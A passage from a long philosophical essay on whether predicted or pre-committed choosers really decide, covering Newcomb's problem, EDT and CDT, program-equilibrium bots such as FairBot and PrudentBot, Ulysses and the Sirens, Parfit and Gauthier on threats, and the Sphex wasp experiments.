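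An observer outside the universe could predict green, because its prediction would never reach the device. Rummens and Cuypers call this external predictability and distinguish it from embedded predictability, where the predictor is part of the same universe as what it predicts. They think Scriven confused the two when he concluded that the available information couldn't imply a correct prediction. The information does imply one, but the predictor can't announce it.

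Rummens's later paper, *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* (2022), adds that a predictor inside the universe can also hold a correct prediction, as long as it doesn't reveal the prediction. Omega is in this position in Newcomb's problem. The contents of the opaque box are a physical record of Omega's prediction, but the chooser can't see them. If the box were transparent, filling it or leaving it empty would reveal the prediction.

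Suppose Omega announces its prediction to a follower of EDT, who trusts what it implies about the box but thinks Omega may have misjudged her. If she hears that she will one-box, she can take $1,000,000 from one box or $1,001,000 from both, so she takes both. If she hears that she will two-box, she can take nothing from one box or $1,000 from both, so she again takes both. The only prediction Omega can truthfully announce to her is therefore that she will two-box, and she wins $1,000. Someone who would one-box after either announcement wins $1,000,000.

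Keeping a prediction secret may not stop the chooser from defying it if she can work it out for herself. In Scriven's version of the puzzle, nobody announces the prediction, but the chooser can work it out because she has the same information and abilities as the predictor. A commenter on Oesterheld's post suggested a program that does this in Newcomb's problem: "Predict what Omega thinks you'll do, then do the opposite."

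The commenter compared this program to the halting problem, the problem of finding a general method for telling whether any given program will eventually stop. Dorst summarises Alan Turing's proof that no program can do this. If one could, it would be possible to build a second program that used the first to predict whether the second would stop, and then did the opposite. Similarly, if Omega is a program that simulates the player, and the player simulates Omega, each may have to simulate the other simulating it, so that neither finishes.

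Another commenter pointed out that Unknowns had banned programs from reading their own code and presumably Omega's. The first commenter replied that a player could contain a subroutine equivalent to Omega without reading any code. Omega therefore can't predict every possible program perfectly, at least if Omega is itself a program. But this excludes only choosers who can predict as well as Omega, so it doesn't restrict Omega to choosers who ignore what they hear.

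Philosophers disagree about how much the paradox resembles the halting problem. Rummens reports Victor Gijsbers's view that every example of the paradox depends on a question that nobody can settle by calculation. Rummens disagrees, because in cases like the one with the default answer, everyone can calculate what will happen.

### What an announcement reveals about agency

Defying predictions is not a sign of agency. Dorst's device defies every prediction it receives, but it is just a switch with two lights. Rummens and Cuypers emphasise that a machine can be contrapredictive, so defying predictions isn't enough for freedom. They also deny that freedom requires it. If someone predicts that I will help my neighbour fix his shed tomorrow, and I see no good reason not to, I can help him freely and make the prediction true.

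The test also groups together very different choosers. A follower of CDT takes both boxes whichever announcement she hears, and so does a program that can only print "two-box". To tell them apart, we have to try other messages, such as the lie about a fee. A chooser whose decision depends on the announcement is not input-insensitive, but one whose decision doesn't may still respond to other messages.

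This is still enough to separate some coin-flip agents. Suppose the coin has landed heads and Omega tells the agent so. She takes one box as planned if Omega gave her a hard-coded rule, but takes both if Omega gave her EDT, because she now knows the opaque box is full. The test doesn't separate tails agents this way, because an agent with CDT and one with a hard-coded rule would each take both boxes after hearing the result.

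Rummens and Cuypers think that the cases most relevant to people lie between always defying predictions and never defying them. A person might go along with most predictions but reject one if she learned that the predictor was using it to manipulate her. Or she might learn that a prediction was based on some biological mechanism behind her preferences, and decide that she no longer wanted to act on those preferences. Rummens and Cuypers call this ability "take-it-or-leave-it control" and conjecture that it is an essential part of human freedom. They say that whether someone can override the mechanism is an empirical question about her brain.

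In *The Paradox of Predictability*, Ismael (2016) imagines that someone predicts one of your voluntary acts and tells you the prediction. Most people think they could adopt a policy of defying such predictions, and that nothing would stop them from carrying it out. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) rejects attempts to draw conclusions about determinism from such cases, and denies that the cases support the view that determinism is compatible with free will.

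The advice test requires only that a different message could have led to a different act, which is much less than either side is arguing about. Even Dorst's device meets that condition, but it has no way to consider whether defying a prediction is a good idea. A person with take-it-or-leave-it control can do this, and she is a much better candidate for agency even if she does exactly what the predictor said.

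### Jeffrey's doubt and Joyce's reply

Richard Jeffrey doubted that Newcomb choosers were making decisions at all, for reasons that don't depend on anyone announcing a prediction. He came to this view late, having earlier tried to reconcile EDT with two-boxing by requiring a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it must still look best to someone who has settled on it. If you settle on one box, you expect the opaque box to be full, and taking the other box as well then looks $1,000 better, so only two-boxing is ratifiable. Jeffrey became dissatisfied with this approach, and Joyce argues that it works only by tacitly assuming CDT.

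Jeffrey eventually gave up trying to say what a Newcomb chooser should do. According to Joyce, his reason was that the chooser has so much evidence linking her act to the state of the world that she can't see her choice as a cause, and so can't see it as a free decision. *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion* (Slezak 2005) quotes Jeffrey comparing Newcomb problems to M. C. Escher's staircase, on which you can keep climbing and arrive back where you started.

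Joyce denies that the evidence has this effect. Suppose that Omega scanned the chooser's brain last week, and that 90% of people with her background take both boxes. Before she thinks about the problem, she is 90% confident that she will too. She then considers the arguments and decides to take one box. Her decision is far better evidence of what she will do than the statistics were, so she is now nearly certain that she will take one box, and confident that last week's scan showed the brain of a one-boxer. She hasn't changed the scan, but she could find out what she would do without consulting the statistics.

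This seems a good answer to the worry that she is a mere spectator of her own act. She can influence how much money she gets, since taking the transparent box causes her to have $1,000 more than she would otherwise have had. So even if Jeffrey was right that she must see her choice as a cause of something, she can see it as a cause of how much she gets. This doesn't show that she can influence the contents of the opaque box, and Joyce, who defends CDT, doesn't think she can.

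Jeffrey's argument also seems to require a very good predictor, even though Newcomb's problem does not. Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, describes a version in which an evil genius has given you a cheque in an envelope. You can pay her £1,000 or keep your money. If she predicted that you would pay, the cheque is for £1,000,000, and otherwise it is for £1,000. Her predictions are right only 60% of the time. According to EDT, paying is worth 0.6 × £1,000,000 + 0.4 × £1,000 − £1,000 = £599,400, and keeping your money is worth 0.4 × £1,000,000 + 0.6 × £1,000 = £400,600. According to CDT, you should keep your money, because you will be £1,000 richer than if you had paid, whatever the cheque is for. The theories conflict here as they do about Omega's boxes, but it is hard to believe that a predictor who is wrong 40% of the time could stop you from regarding your choice as your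 own.

Gallow also discusses Reuben Stern's suggestion that a person might have a way of choosing that the genius can't predict. If you have one, EDT recommends using it to keep your money, because your choice then gives no evidence about the cheque. Stern concludes that the dispute between EDT and CDT is really about the nature of choice. Gallow disagrees, because followers of CDT would keep their money whether or not anyone could predict their choice. Both theories have an answer to what a predictable chooser should do, so neither treats her predictability as a reason to think she has no decision to make.

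### Slezak's hidden self-reference

Slezak agrees with Jeffrey that there is no right choice in Newcomb's problem, and tries to explain why. He argues that the predictor is only a mirror. When the chooser tries to work out what the predictor has done, she has to think about it thinking about her, and so about the decision she is still trying to make. He compares this with a prisoner's dilemma against an exact duplicate. In this game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In Slezak's view, the chooser is playing this game against herself without realising it.

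He then gives the argument a logical form:

1. I choose the opposite of whatever the demon predicts.
2. The demon predicts whatever I choose.
3. So I choose the opposite of whatever I choose.

The conclusion resembles the Liar paradox, in which the sentence "This sentence is false" seems to be true if it is false and false if it is true. Slezak infers that Newcomb's problem is incoherent in the same way, and that it therefore raises no question about how to choose rationally.

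The first line is the weak point because it describes a contrapredictive chooser, and nothing in Newcomb's problem makes people want to do the opposite of what Omega predicted. A chooser might hope that Omega has predicted one-boxing, so that she can take both boxes and get $1,001,000. But if she thought Omega had predicted two-boxing, she wouldn't want to take only the opaque box, which would be empty. Two-boxing is her best reply to either prediction, so Omega can predict it without contradiction. A one-boxer who wants Omega to have foreseen her choice is even easier to predict.

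Slezak also suggests a way to carry out the experiment. Citing Benjamin Libet, he says that the brain activity preceding a voluntary movement begins about 400 milliseconds before a person is conscious of deciding. Electrodes on the scalp could detect this activity, and a computer could fill or empty the box before the person knew what she had chosen. Even if the apparatus worked as well as Slezak hopes, there would be no contradiction, because the computer would respond to the beginning of her decision and she would then finish making it. This counts against his diagnosis, since nobody could build an apparatus that made a contradiction true.

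Slezak has a better point about the timing of the prediction. Many writers assume that an earlier brain state causes both the prediction and the decision. He replies that this leaves time in which the chooser might try to outwit Omega by deciding differently, although a reliable predictor would have foreseen that too. If Omega instead responds to the decision itself, it seems to need information from the future.

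Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, avoids this dilemma by separating the decision from the act. The decision is a state of mind that causes the act and can exist well before it. If Omega detects the decision before filling the boxes, the decision causes both the prediction and the act, and no information has to travel back in time. Spohn had been an "ardent two-boxer" since 1976, but he came to think that on this account even a follower of CDT should decide to take one box, since the decision helps cause the money to be there.

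One objection to Spohn's account is that people usually hear about the boxes after Omega has filled them. Spohn answers that you may have been committed to one-boxing all along, just by being rational, and may discover this by deliberating. He compares this commitment to your belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which you probably held before anyone asked you about it. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account.

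If Spohn is right, a predicted chooser does decide, but earlier than she thinks. This makes it less clear what advice could do for her once she is standing in front of the boxes. In discussing a related puzzle, Spohn says that being truly decided rules out even the thought of reconsidering. Someone decided in this sense would listen to a friend's argument at the boxes and then do what she had already decided to do. She might have been open to advice on the day she formed the commitment, if there was such a day. Joyce's chooser is open to advice until she makes up her mind, so she fits the advice test more easily.

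### Whether a deliberator can predict herself

In Joyce's reply to Jeffrey, the chooser, while still deciding, is 90% confident that she will take both boxes. Isaac Levi thought this was impossible because, in a phrase Slezak quotes, "deliberation crowds out prediction". Spohn has long taken a similar position. In his decision diagrams, the agent has beliefs about the prediction and the money but not about her own act, which she controls.

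One argument for this view is that such probabilities are hard to measure by bets. Another is that they would be useless, because you need to know how good your options are, not how likely you are to take them. Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), and Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), found the arguments against self-prediction unconvincing. The argument from betting does seem weak. Even if offering a bet changes the probability it is meant to measure, there could still have been a probability beforehand, just as water has a temperature before a thermometer warms it.

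An example from Gallow's review shows how the probabilities could be useful. You must drink from one of two vials, and the evil genius has put poison in the one she predicted you would choose. She is again 60% reliable. Let x be the probability that you will choose the left vial. The probability that the poison is on the left is then

0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x.

If you are sure you will choose left, the left vial has a 60% chance of containing poison, so CDT favours the right. If you are sure you will choose right, it favours the left. In Joyce's version of CDT, you deliberate until x reaches 0.5, when both vials seem equally likely to contain poison, and then pick one. If Levi is correct, you have no value of x to put into the formula while deliberating, so you can't use Joyce's method.

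Others have argued on logical grounds that self-prediction is impossible. Slezak quotes Frederic Schick's claim that "logic alone rules out our knowing the whole truth about ourselves", and Takács (2025) claims that even a fully deterministic agent can't predict its own future states. Self-prediction may be impossible for an agent that does the opposite of whatever it predicts, or that would have to predict every detail of its own thinking, but this is harder to accept for every agent and every act. A chooser who does what she expects to do will be right whatever she predicts, and most people can predict whether they will have breakfast tomorrow.

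### An agent who hears that her output is fixed

This dispute affects what an agent should conclude if someone tells her that her output is fixed. Suppose first that she doesn't learn what the output is, like a coin-flip agent who knows that she has a hard-coded rule. She can reasonably believe that there is a 50% chance that she will take one box. If Levi and Spohn are right that nobody can hold such a probability about an act she is choosing, then she isn't choosing it. If Rabinowicz and Hájek are right that people can hold such probabilities while they deliberate, her 50% doesn't show whether she is deciding. That depends on whether reaching a different conclusion would have changed what she did. It wouldn't have, because of her rule, so on this view too she has no decision to make about the boxes.

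The two sides differ more about an agent who has an installed theory and hears only that someone has settled her output. If she concludes that she has a 50% chance of one-boxing, Levi's view implies that she must set that probability aside to deliberate, while Hájek's allows her to keep it and revise it as she decides. Neither view gives her a reason to stop deliberating, because her conclusion will still determine which boxes she takes.

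Now suppose that Omega tells her which output it is. If she is completely certain that she will take both boxes, then on Levi's view she has nothing left to deliberate about. Joyce's reply to Jeffrey is less helpful here than it was with statistics. A decision to take one box can outweigh the fact that 90% of similar people take both, but not the word of someone she regards as infallible. To believe that she will take one box, she has to start doubting Omega.

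If she allows a small chance that she will do something else, a different problem arises. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain to take a worse act and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. Suppose a machine expects to press button A, which pays $10, while button B pays $100. It would press B only if radiation had damaged its memory, and the damage would cost $1,000 to repair. A machine that follows EDT values pressing B at $100 − $1,000 = −$900, so it presses A. Telling the machine that it will press A therefore helps to make it do so. A machine that follows CDT would press B, because pressing B wouldn't cause the damage.

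This machine can respond to advice. If an engineer told it that its memory was intact and that it could press B without any fault, it would press B. Its belief that its output is fixed keeps it from pressing B, as a hard-coded rule would in a different machine, but advice can correct that belief.

The commenters on Oesterheld's post considered a program that reads its own source code and finds that it will take one box. The commenter who had invented TMP3 thought that such a proof wouldn't constrain the choice "so much as predict it", since the proof would already have accounted for any temptation to two-box just to prove it wrong. Unknowns thought the same would be true of a person who discovered that she had a one-boxing gene. She might decide to take both boxes and then be "overwhelmed with a sudden desire to one-box", or she might think again and change her mind. Unknowns treated these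 as two ways for the same prediction to come true. But if she thinks again, she is persuaded to take one box, whereas if the desire overwhelms her after she has decided, she is closer to Mentok's victim.

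## Programs that always cooperate and people who bind themselves

In the cases so far, a coin, a gene or an earlier state of the brain fixed the chooser's act. People also fix acts on purpose. A programmer can write a program that gives the same answer to everything, and someone who expects to be tempted can make it impossible to give in. In such cases somebody made a decision and could have taken advice about it, but whoever acts later may not be the one who decided.

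### Programs that read each other's code

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between two computer programs, each of which receives the other's source code as input. In an example the paper quotes, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Suppose also that if only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

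The two simplest programs ignore their input. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. A slightly more complex program compares the opponent's code with its own and cooperates only if they match. This program is safe but fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding an irrelevant comment to one copy makes the other defect against it.

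FairBot is more flexible. It looks for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if there is a proof and defects otherwise. As long as the axioms prove only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although mutual defection also seems consistent with how they work. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which states that if a system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. If there is a proof of P, then P is true, because FairBot cooperates when it has a proof that its opponent will cooperate. The axioms are strong enough to prove this fact about FairBot's code, so by Löb's theorem they also prove P. No matching argument leads to defection, because FairBot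 defects when it lacks a proof of cooperation, not when it has a proof of defection.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, although it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to fix this. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against DefectBot. For the second proof, it may also assume that the axioms of arithmetic are consistent.

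Against CooperateBot, this works as follows:

1. CooperateBot cooperates with everyone, so there is a proof that it will cooperate with PrudentBot.
2. CooperateBot would cooperate with DefectBot too, so there is no proof that it would defect.
3. PrudentBot lacks the second proof, so it defects and gets 3, and CooperateBot gets 0.

Against FairBot, it takes longer:

1. DefectBot never cooperates, so consistent axioms can't prove that it does. FairBot would therefore defect against DefectBot, and PrudentBot has its second proof. (It needs the extra assumption here because inconsistent axioms would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates.)
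2. PrudentBot will now cooperate if there is a proof that FairBot will cooperate with it. FairBot will cooperate if there is a proof that PrudentBot will.
3. Let P be the statement that both cooperate. If there is a proof of P, each program has what it needs, and both cooperate. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof of P.
4. Both programs cooperate and get 2.

The table shows what each program gets against each opponent.

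| Program | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as the others in every column, but only because it checks how its opponent would treat a third program. Barasz and colleagues prove that a program of this general type can't cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot if it checks only how the opponent will treat it. Both opponents would provably cooperate with it, so it couldn't tell them apart, even though they would have acted differently with a different partner.

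### A player without a problem of its own

CooperateBot has a row in the table, as PrudentBot does, but it is only a player in someone else's decision problem and has none of its own. Anyone who writes a program for this game has to decide how that program should treat CooperateBot, and defecting against it earns more than cooperating. Advising CooperateBot is pointless, because it would cooperate even if you told it that PrudentBot will exploit it. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai asks how an algorithm should choose its output and rejects the answer that it should just run its code, but that is the only answer available for CooperateBot.

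Barasz and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to answer readers who may feel that PrudentBot treats CooperateBot unfairly. You have a cold and must decide whether to go out and infect your friends. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, but you know that it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus corresponds to CooperateBot. Nobody thinks you should infect your friends to repay the virus for not mutating.

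In a post also called *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, LaVictoire adds that the world isn't divided into agents and non-agents, and that we can treat any natural phenomenon that doesn't predict our actions as a CooperateBot or a DefectBot. He makes an exception for things whose welfare we care about. If you would rather cooperate with something than exploit it, your payoffs are no longer those of a prisoner's dilemma. So you can care about something that has no decision to make. The paper makes another exception for a virus intelligent enough to predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly, which one might well negotiate with.

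FairBot and PrudentBot respond to their opponents, but they would be hard to advise too. You could mislead either one with a false copy of its opponent's code, but no argument for being more generous would have any effect. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes a program that comes a little closer to deliberating, because it tries to prove that if it cooperates, its opponent will too. But it still can't consider whether its rule is a good one.

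### Advising the programmer

The programmer can use advice about which program to submit. In LaVictoire's description of the game, you write the program and receive its winnings. Game theorists call a pair of programs an equilibrium if neither programmer could do better by submitting a different one. Two FairBots are in equilibrium, but two CooperateBots are not, because either programmer could get 3 instead of 2 by switching to DefectBot.

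Sometimes the advice might favour CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues describe a program called TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets a payoff of 2 against TrollBot, and PrudentBot gets 1. A programmer who expected to meet many TrollBots, and had to submit one of these two programs, might sensibly reason that she should choose CooperateBot, although the program itself does no reasoning.

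The programmer and the program also act at different times, and they may have different information and goals. A theory that gives the programmer good advice may therefore be the wrong theory for the program. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, observes that standard decision theory requires agents to privilege their perspective at the time of decision. The programmer and the program decide at different times, if the program decides at all.

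In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer can recommend submitting one-boxing code before Omega makes its prediction. A commenter on *Why one-box?*, an online post about the problem, objected that you can't submit one program and then run another. Someone defending the two-boxer accepted this but replied that the benefits of the code outweigh the disadvantage of making an irrational decision later.

The defender offered a game to show that this isn't contradictory. You first choose a colour and then a number from 1 to 4, and you win that number of dollars. Red adds nothing, while blue adds $5 but forces you to take 1 as your number. Blue is the better colour, since it gives you $6 and red gives you at most $4. The best number is still 4, but choosing the best colour leaves you with 1, the worst number.

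The game supports the two-boxer's claim that a good first choice can lead to a bad second one. But someone who picks blue doesn't make a bad choice when she ends up with 1, because the rules leave her no choice of number. Similarly, if the submitted program is a single line that prints "one-box", it makes no second decision to criticise. The two-boxer needs a program that still has a decision to make when it reaches the boxes.

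### Ulysses and his crew

People can also play both parts by making a decision they cannot change later. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has to sail past the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. On the advice of the goddess Circe, he blocks his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast so that he can listen safely. He orders them to tie him tighter if he asks to be freed. When he hears the song, he signals them to untie him, but they tighten the ropes and keep rowing.

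Ulysses could take advice before the voyage, and he did. While the Sirens are singing, advising him to stay on the ship would be pointless, because the ropes hold him there even if he concludes that he should swim to them. In this respect he resembles a coin-flip agent with a hard-coded rule. We can praise him for ordering his crew to tie him to the mast, but not for staying there.

The crew are a harder case for the advice test. On a crude version of the test, someone who ignores everything you tell them about a choice isn't an agent with respect to that choice. The crew ignore everything Ulysses tells them about whether to release him, but they do so for a reason he explained beforehand, and without that explanation they would have obeyed him. They are also still deciding what to do. If the mast caught fire, they could see that his earlier order hadn't allowed for this, and cut him loose.

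The crew differ from Professor Evidentia, who put her fingers in her ears because the news would have changed what she did. They can see Ulysses struggling and understand what he wants, but they have already decided how much weight to give it. (This is risky, because they would also ignore him if he had noticed a real danger that they couldn't see.) A better test would therefore require that advice could have made a difference at some point while the chooser was settling what to do. The crew would pass, because a different briefing would have led them to act differently, but CooperateBot would still fail, because only its programmer could ever have taken the advice.

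### A drug against threats

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) discusses a more extreme kind of self-binding, which he calls Schelling's Case. A robber threatens to kill your children one by one unless you open your safe. Even if you open it, he may kill you all to avoid being caught. You have a drug that will make you very irrational for a while. If you take it, the robber will see that threats no longer work on you and you are in no state to call the police, so he will have less reason to kill anyone. Parfit thinks it would be rational to take the drug.

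While the drug lasts, you beat your children because you love them and burn your manuscripts because you want to preserve them. A friend could have given you good advice before you took the drug. Afterwards, their advice might still affect you, but in the wrong direction. Parfit allows that you might do things because you believe they are irrational, in which case being told "don't burn that" could make you burn it.

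You would therefore be sensitive to advice while drugged, and more obviously so than the crew are when they ignore Ulysses. But a friend who saved your manuscripts by urging you to burn them would be manipulating you. The advice test only sets a minimum condition for agency, so you could pass it without being in a good position to make decisions.

### Good dispositions and bad acts

The philosopher David Gauthier thought that if it is rational to give yourself a disposition, it can also be rational to act on it, even when the act makes you worse off. *Assure and Threaten* (1994) retells a story from Hume, with Gauthier as one of two farmers. His crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later, and both would do better if they harvested together. But Gauthier is about to retire to Florida, so once the neighbour has helped him, he has nothing to gain by helping in return. The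 neighbour can see this, and Gauthier is a poor liar, so he gets no help unless he can sincerely promise to return it.

A person can't sincerely promise to do something they think they will have good reason not to do. Gauthier concludes that someone deciding whether to promise help should judge whole courses of action. They can promise and keep their word, or not promise, but they can't sincerely promise while planning to break their word. Promising and keeping their word is the best course they can choose, and Gauthier thinks this gives them sufficient reason to help when the time comes.

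Parfit thinks this kind of argument proves too much. Suppose you and he are on a desert island and you have a bomb. You can make him your slave by threatening to blow you both up, so he makes himself disposed to ignore threats. Each of you can tell what the other is disposed to do, so you stop threatening him. One day, in a momentary lapse, you tell him to hand over a coconut or die, and he knows you mean it.

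Parfit considers three versions of Gauthier's view:

- It is rational to act on a disposition that you had good reason to acquire. Parfit must then keep the coconut and die.
- You must also still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made your life go better. This seems to save him, but Parfit adds that ignoring threats once saved his life, and that rescuers have just landed on the beach. On this version, he must still keep the coconut and die.
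- The disposition must be making your life go better now. This lets him hand over the coconut. But it also lets the farmer leave for Florida as soon as his own crops are in, so it no longer supports keeping promises.

Gauthier objected that the crazy acts in the robbery are good for the victim, because they convince the robber that threats are useless. Parfit replied by changing the story so that the robber sees the victim take the drug and knows what it does. In this version, burning the manuscripts achieves nothing, but on Gauthier's view it is still rational, because it results from a disposition that was worth having. Parfit finds this hard to believe, and it seems a serious problem for the general principle. The problem is less damaging to Gauthier's case for keeping promises, since the farmer is following a plan he understands.

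In *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, Chappell uses Parfit's argument against Eliezer Yudkowsky, who recommends judging what is reasonable by looking at which agents leave with the most money. Yudkowsky also thinks you should never find yourself envying someone else's mere choices. Chappell imagines a demon who scans people's brains and tortures anyone who is too rational. Being irrational would then be very useful, but irrational acts still wouldn't be reasonable. Chappell adds that a two-boxer doesn't really envy the one-boxer's choice. She wishes she had been disposed to one-box when Omega made its prediction and could then have surprised it by taking both boxes.

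One commenter replied, much as Yudkowsky and Soares do about unfair problems, that the demon responds to how you think, not to what you would do. But in another of Chappell's examples, Tom straps on a bomb and threatens to blow himself and Joe up unless Joe shines his shoes. Joe gives in, and later takes a pill that makes him ignore threats. Tom can see this and leaves him alone, until a mental glitch makes Tom threaten Joe again. Joe ignores him and they both die. Tom's usual behaviour does depend on what Joe would do, so the commenter's reply doesn't answer this example.

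Being disposed to ignore threats can be better for Joe on average even if ignoring a particular threat is worse for him. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Joe loses 1 unit of value each day he shines Tom's shoes, that he would lose 100,000 in the explosion, and that Tom threatens a person who ignores threats only one day in a million. If Joe ignores threats, he loses an average of 100,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.1 units a day, which is much better than losing 1. But on the day that Tom mistakenly threatens him, Joe loses 100,000 if he ignores the threat and 1 if he gives in.

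A defender of logical decision theories can say that Joe should stick to the better policy and accept the occasional disaster. Chappell would answer that this shows only that Joe was right to take the pill. Parfit reports a similar objection to Gauthier by Shelly Kagan. Suppose a theory implies that you should believe a rival theory because believing it would be good for you. If the first theory is true, the rival is false, and if the first theory is false, its implications don't support the rival. Likewise, a follower of CDT who recommends writing one-boxing code hasn't admitted that one-boxing is rational. But Kagan's argument doesn't show which theory is correct, and defenders of logical theories have other reasons for one-boxing.

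All of this assumes that Joe has a decision to make when Tom threatens him. If the pill works like Ulysses's ropes, so that Joe would keep quiet even after deciding to give in, his only decision is whether to take the pill. If it works by changing what he finds convincing, we can still ask whether he was right to ignore Tom.

Gauthier and Parfit largely agree about what it takes to have such a choice. For Gauthier, an act is possible for a rational person if she would, or at least might, do it given sufficient reason. For Parfit, she could have acted differently if nothing stopped her except her own desires or dispositions. On both accounts, Ulysses's crew could have released him, but he couldn't have released himself. A tails agent with a hard-coded rule seems to be in the same position as Ulysses, since the rule would defeat any decision to take one box.

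### When Omega is the programmer

Ulysses tied himself up to survive, and his crew wanted him to survive too. The robbery victim took the drug to save himself and his children. The programmer who submits PrudentBot keeps what it wins. In each case, we can ask whether fixing the later act served the purpose of the person who arranged it.

In Treutlein's story, Omega tosses a coin to choose what its creature will do, and nothing suggests that Omega cares how much the creature wins. A programmer might naturally ask Heighn's question, which procedure you would want to run, but here the coin toss determines the procedure. Nobody could have advised the creature before the toss, because it didn't exist yet. Someone could have advised Omega, but if Omega had wanted its creature to be rich, it wouldn't have needed the coin. It could have filled the opaque box and built a two-boxer, who would have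 collected $1,001,000.

The creature therefore has no reason to be glad of its rule. Suppose that a surgeon, whom Omega somehow failed to foresee, offers to remove a hard-coded rule before the creature finds out how the coin landed. In the version where the coin alone determines what is in the box, the creature can expect $500,500 if it keeps the rule. If it has the rule removed and takes both boxes, it can expect

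0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000.

The agent learns nothing about the coin from its choice about the operation or from taking both boxes afterwards, so CDT and EDT agree that it should pay up to $500 for the operation. Ulysses, by contrast, would have been foolish to pay someone to loosen the ropes before he reached the Sirens.

But whether a chooser can decide now doesn't depend on whether anyone had a good reason for making it the way it is. A CooperateBot typed by accident would be the same program as one that a careful programmer submitted, and equally impossible to advise. Omega's indifference also doesn't stop a creature with an installed theory from wanting money and thinking about how to get it. One of Ulysses's crew could explain that he was ignoring his captain because of the Sirens, whereas a tails agent with a hard-coded rule who took both boxes after deciding to take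 one could only cite the coin.

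## Wasps, thermostats and rocks: testing for agency by changing the circumstances

A wasp can't take advice or explain why it did something, but we can change its circumstances and see whether it acts differently. In the best-known experiment, a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow to feed her young. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside to inspect the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. According to the usual story, she will do this forty times and never drag the cricket straight in.

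An engineer called Wooldridge told the story in a 1963 book about the brain, and Douglas Hofstadter and the philosopher Daniel Dennett spread it. Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical. Dennett used the word in discussing free will, because people may fear that they are sphexish too, only less obviously. The wasp resembles a coin-flip agent with a hard-coded rule. Her routine suits her normal circumstances, and we notice how rigid it is only when somebody changes them.

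### Moving the cricket

The story is misleading, as Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, found when he traced it back to the French naturalist Henri Fabre. Fabre did move one wasp's cricket forty times in the 1870s without changing her routine. But he also tried wasps of the same species in another colony, and after a few attempts they dragged their crickets straight in. Later researchers repeated the experiment with other species and other prey:

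| Researcher | Result |
|---|---|
| Fabre (1879) | One wasp repeated the routine forty times, but wasps in another colony soon abandoned it |
| George and Elizabeth Peckham (around 1900) | One wasp, tested on three days, never repeated it more than seven times |
| Baerends (1941) | Wasps repeated it up to twenty times before dragging the prey in |
| Teschner (1959) | Wasps of one species repeated it at most three or four times |
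| Brockmann (1985) | Of 31 wasps, 12 repeated it all fifteen times, 10 broke out of it, 5 gave up looking for the prey and 4 did not finish for other reasons |

Wooldridge's probable source was a 1931 book by H. G. Wells and two co-authors, which mentions the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph as Fabre's. Wooldridge left that result out, and the people who quoted him didn't check.

The repetition may also be less pointless than it looks. Some wasps turn round inside the burrow to come out head first and grab the prey. Brockmann thought that going back in protected her wasps against prey getting stuck in the entrance. Teschner watched a wasp on a steep slope whose caterpillar slid away six times. On the seventh attempt, the wasp gripped it by the middle instead of the front and held it back with her legs while she turned.

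A wasp that is rigid about inspecting may be flexible about other things. Baerends studied a species that looks after several nests at once. He changed the number of caterpillars in artificial plaster nests and showed that a wasp inspects a nest once, then adjusts how much food she brings to it for the rest of the day. So even a wasp that never stopped inspecting might be like the person with one narrow rule about Omega's boxes, who is open to reason about everything else.

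Keijzer concludes that wasp behaviour is neither completely fixed nor completely variable. A change in the routine is also hard to interpret. A wasp might drag the cricket in the fifth time because leaving it outside has stopped working, or just because her urge to inspect has worn off. To find out which, we would need to vary what happens to the cricket while keeping the number of inspections the same.

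### Intervening on mechanisms

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) turn this kind of experiment into a general procedure. They define an agent as something that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, however well it stops the water, because it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider.

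Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. A piece of cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%,

and if it goes left, its chance is 30%. The procedure for testing whether the mouse is an agent goes roughly like this:

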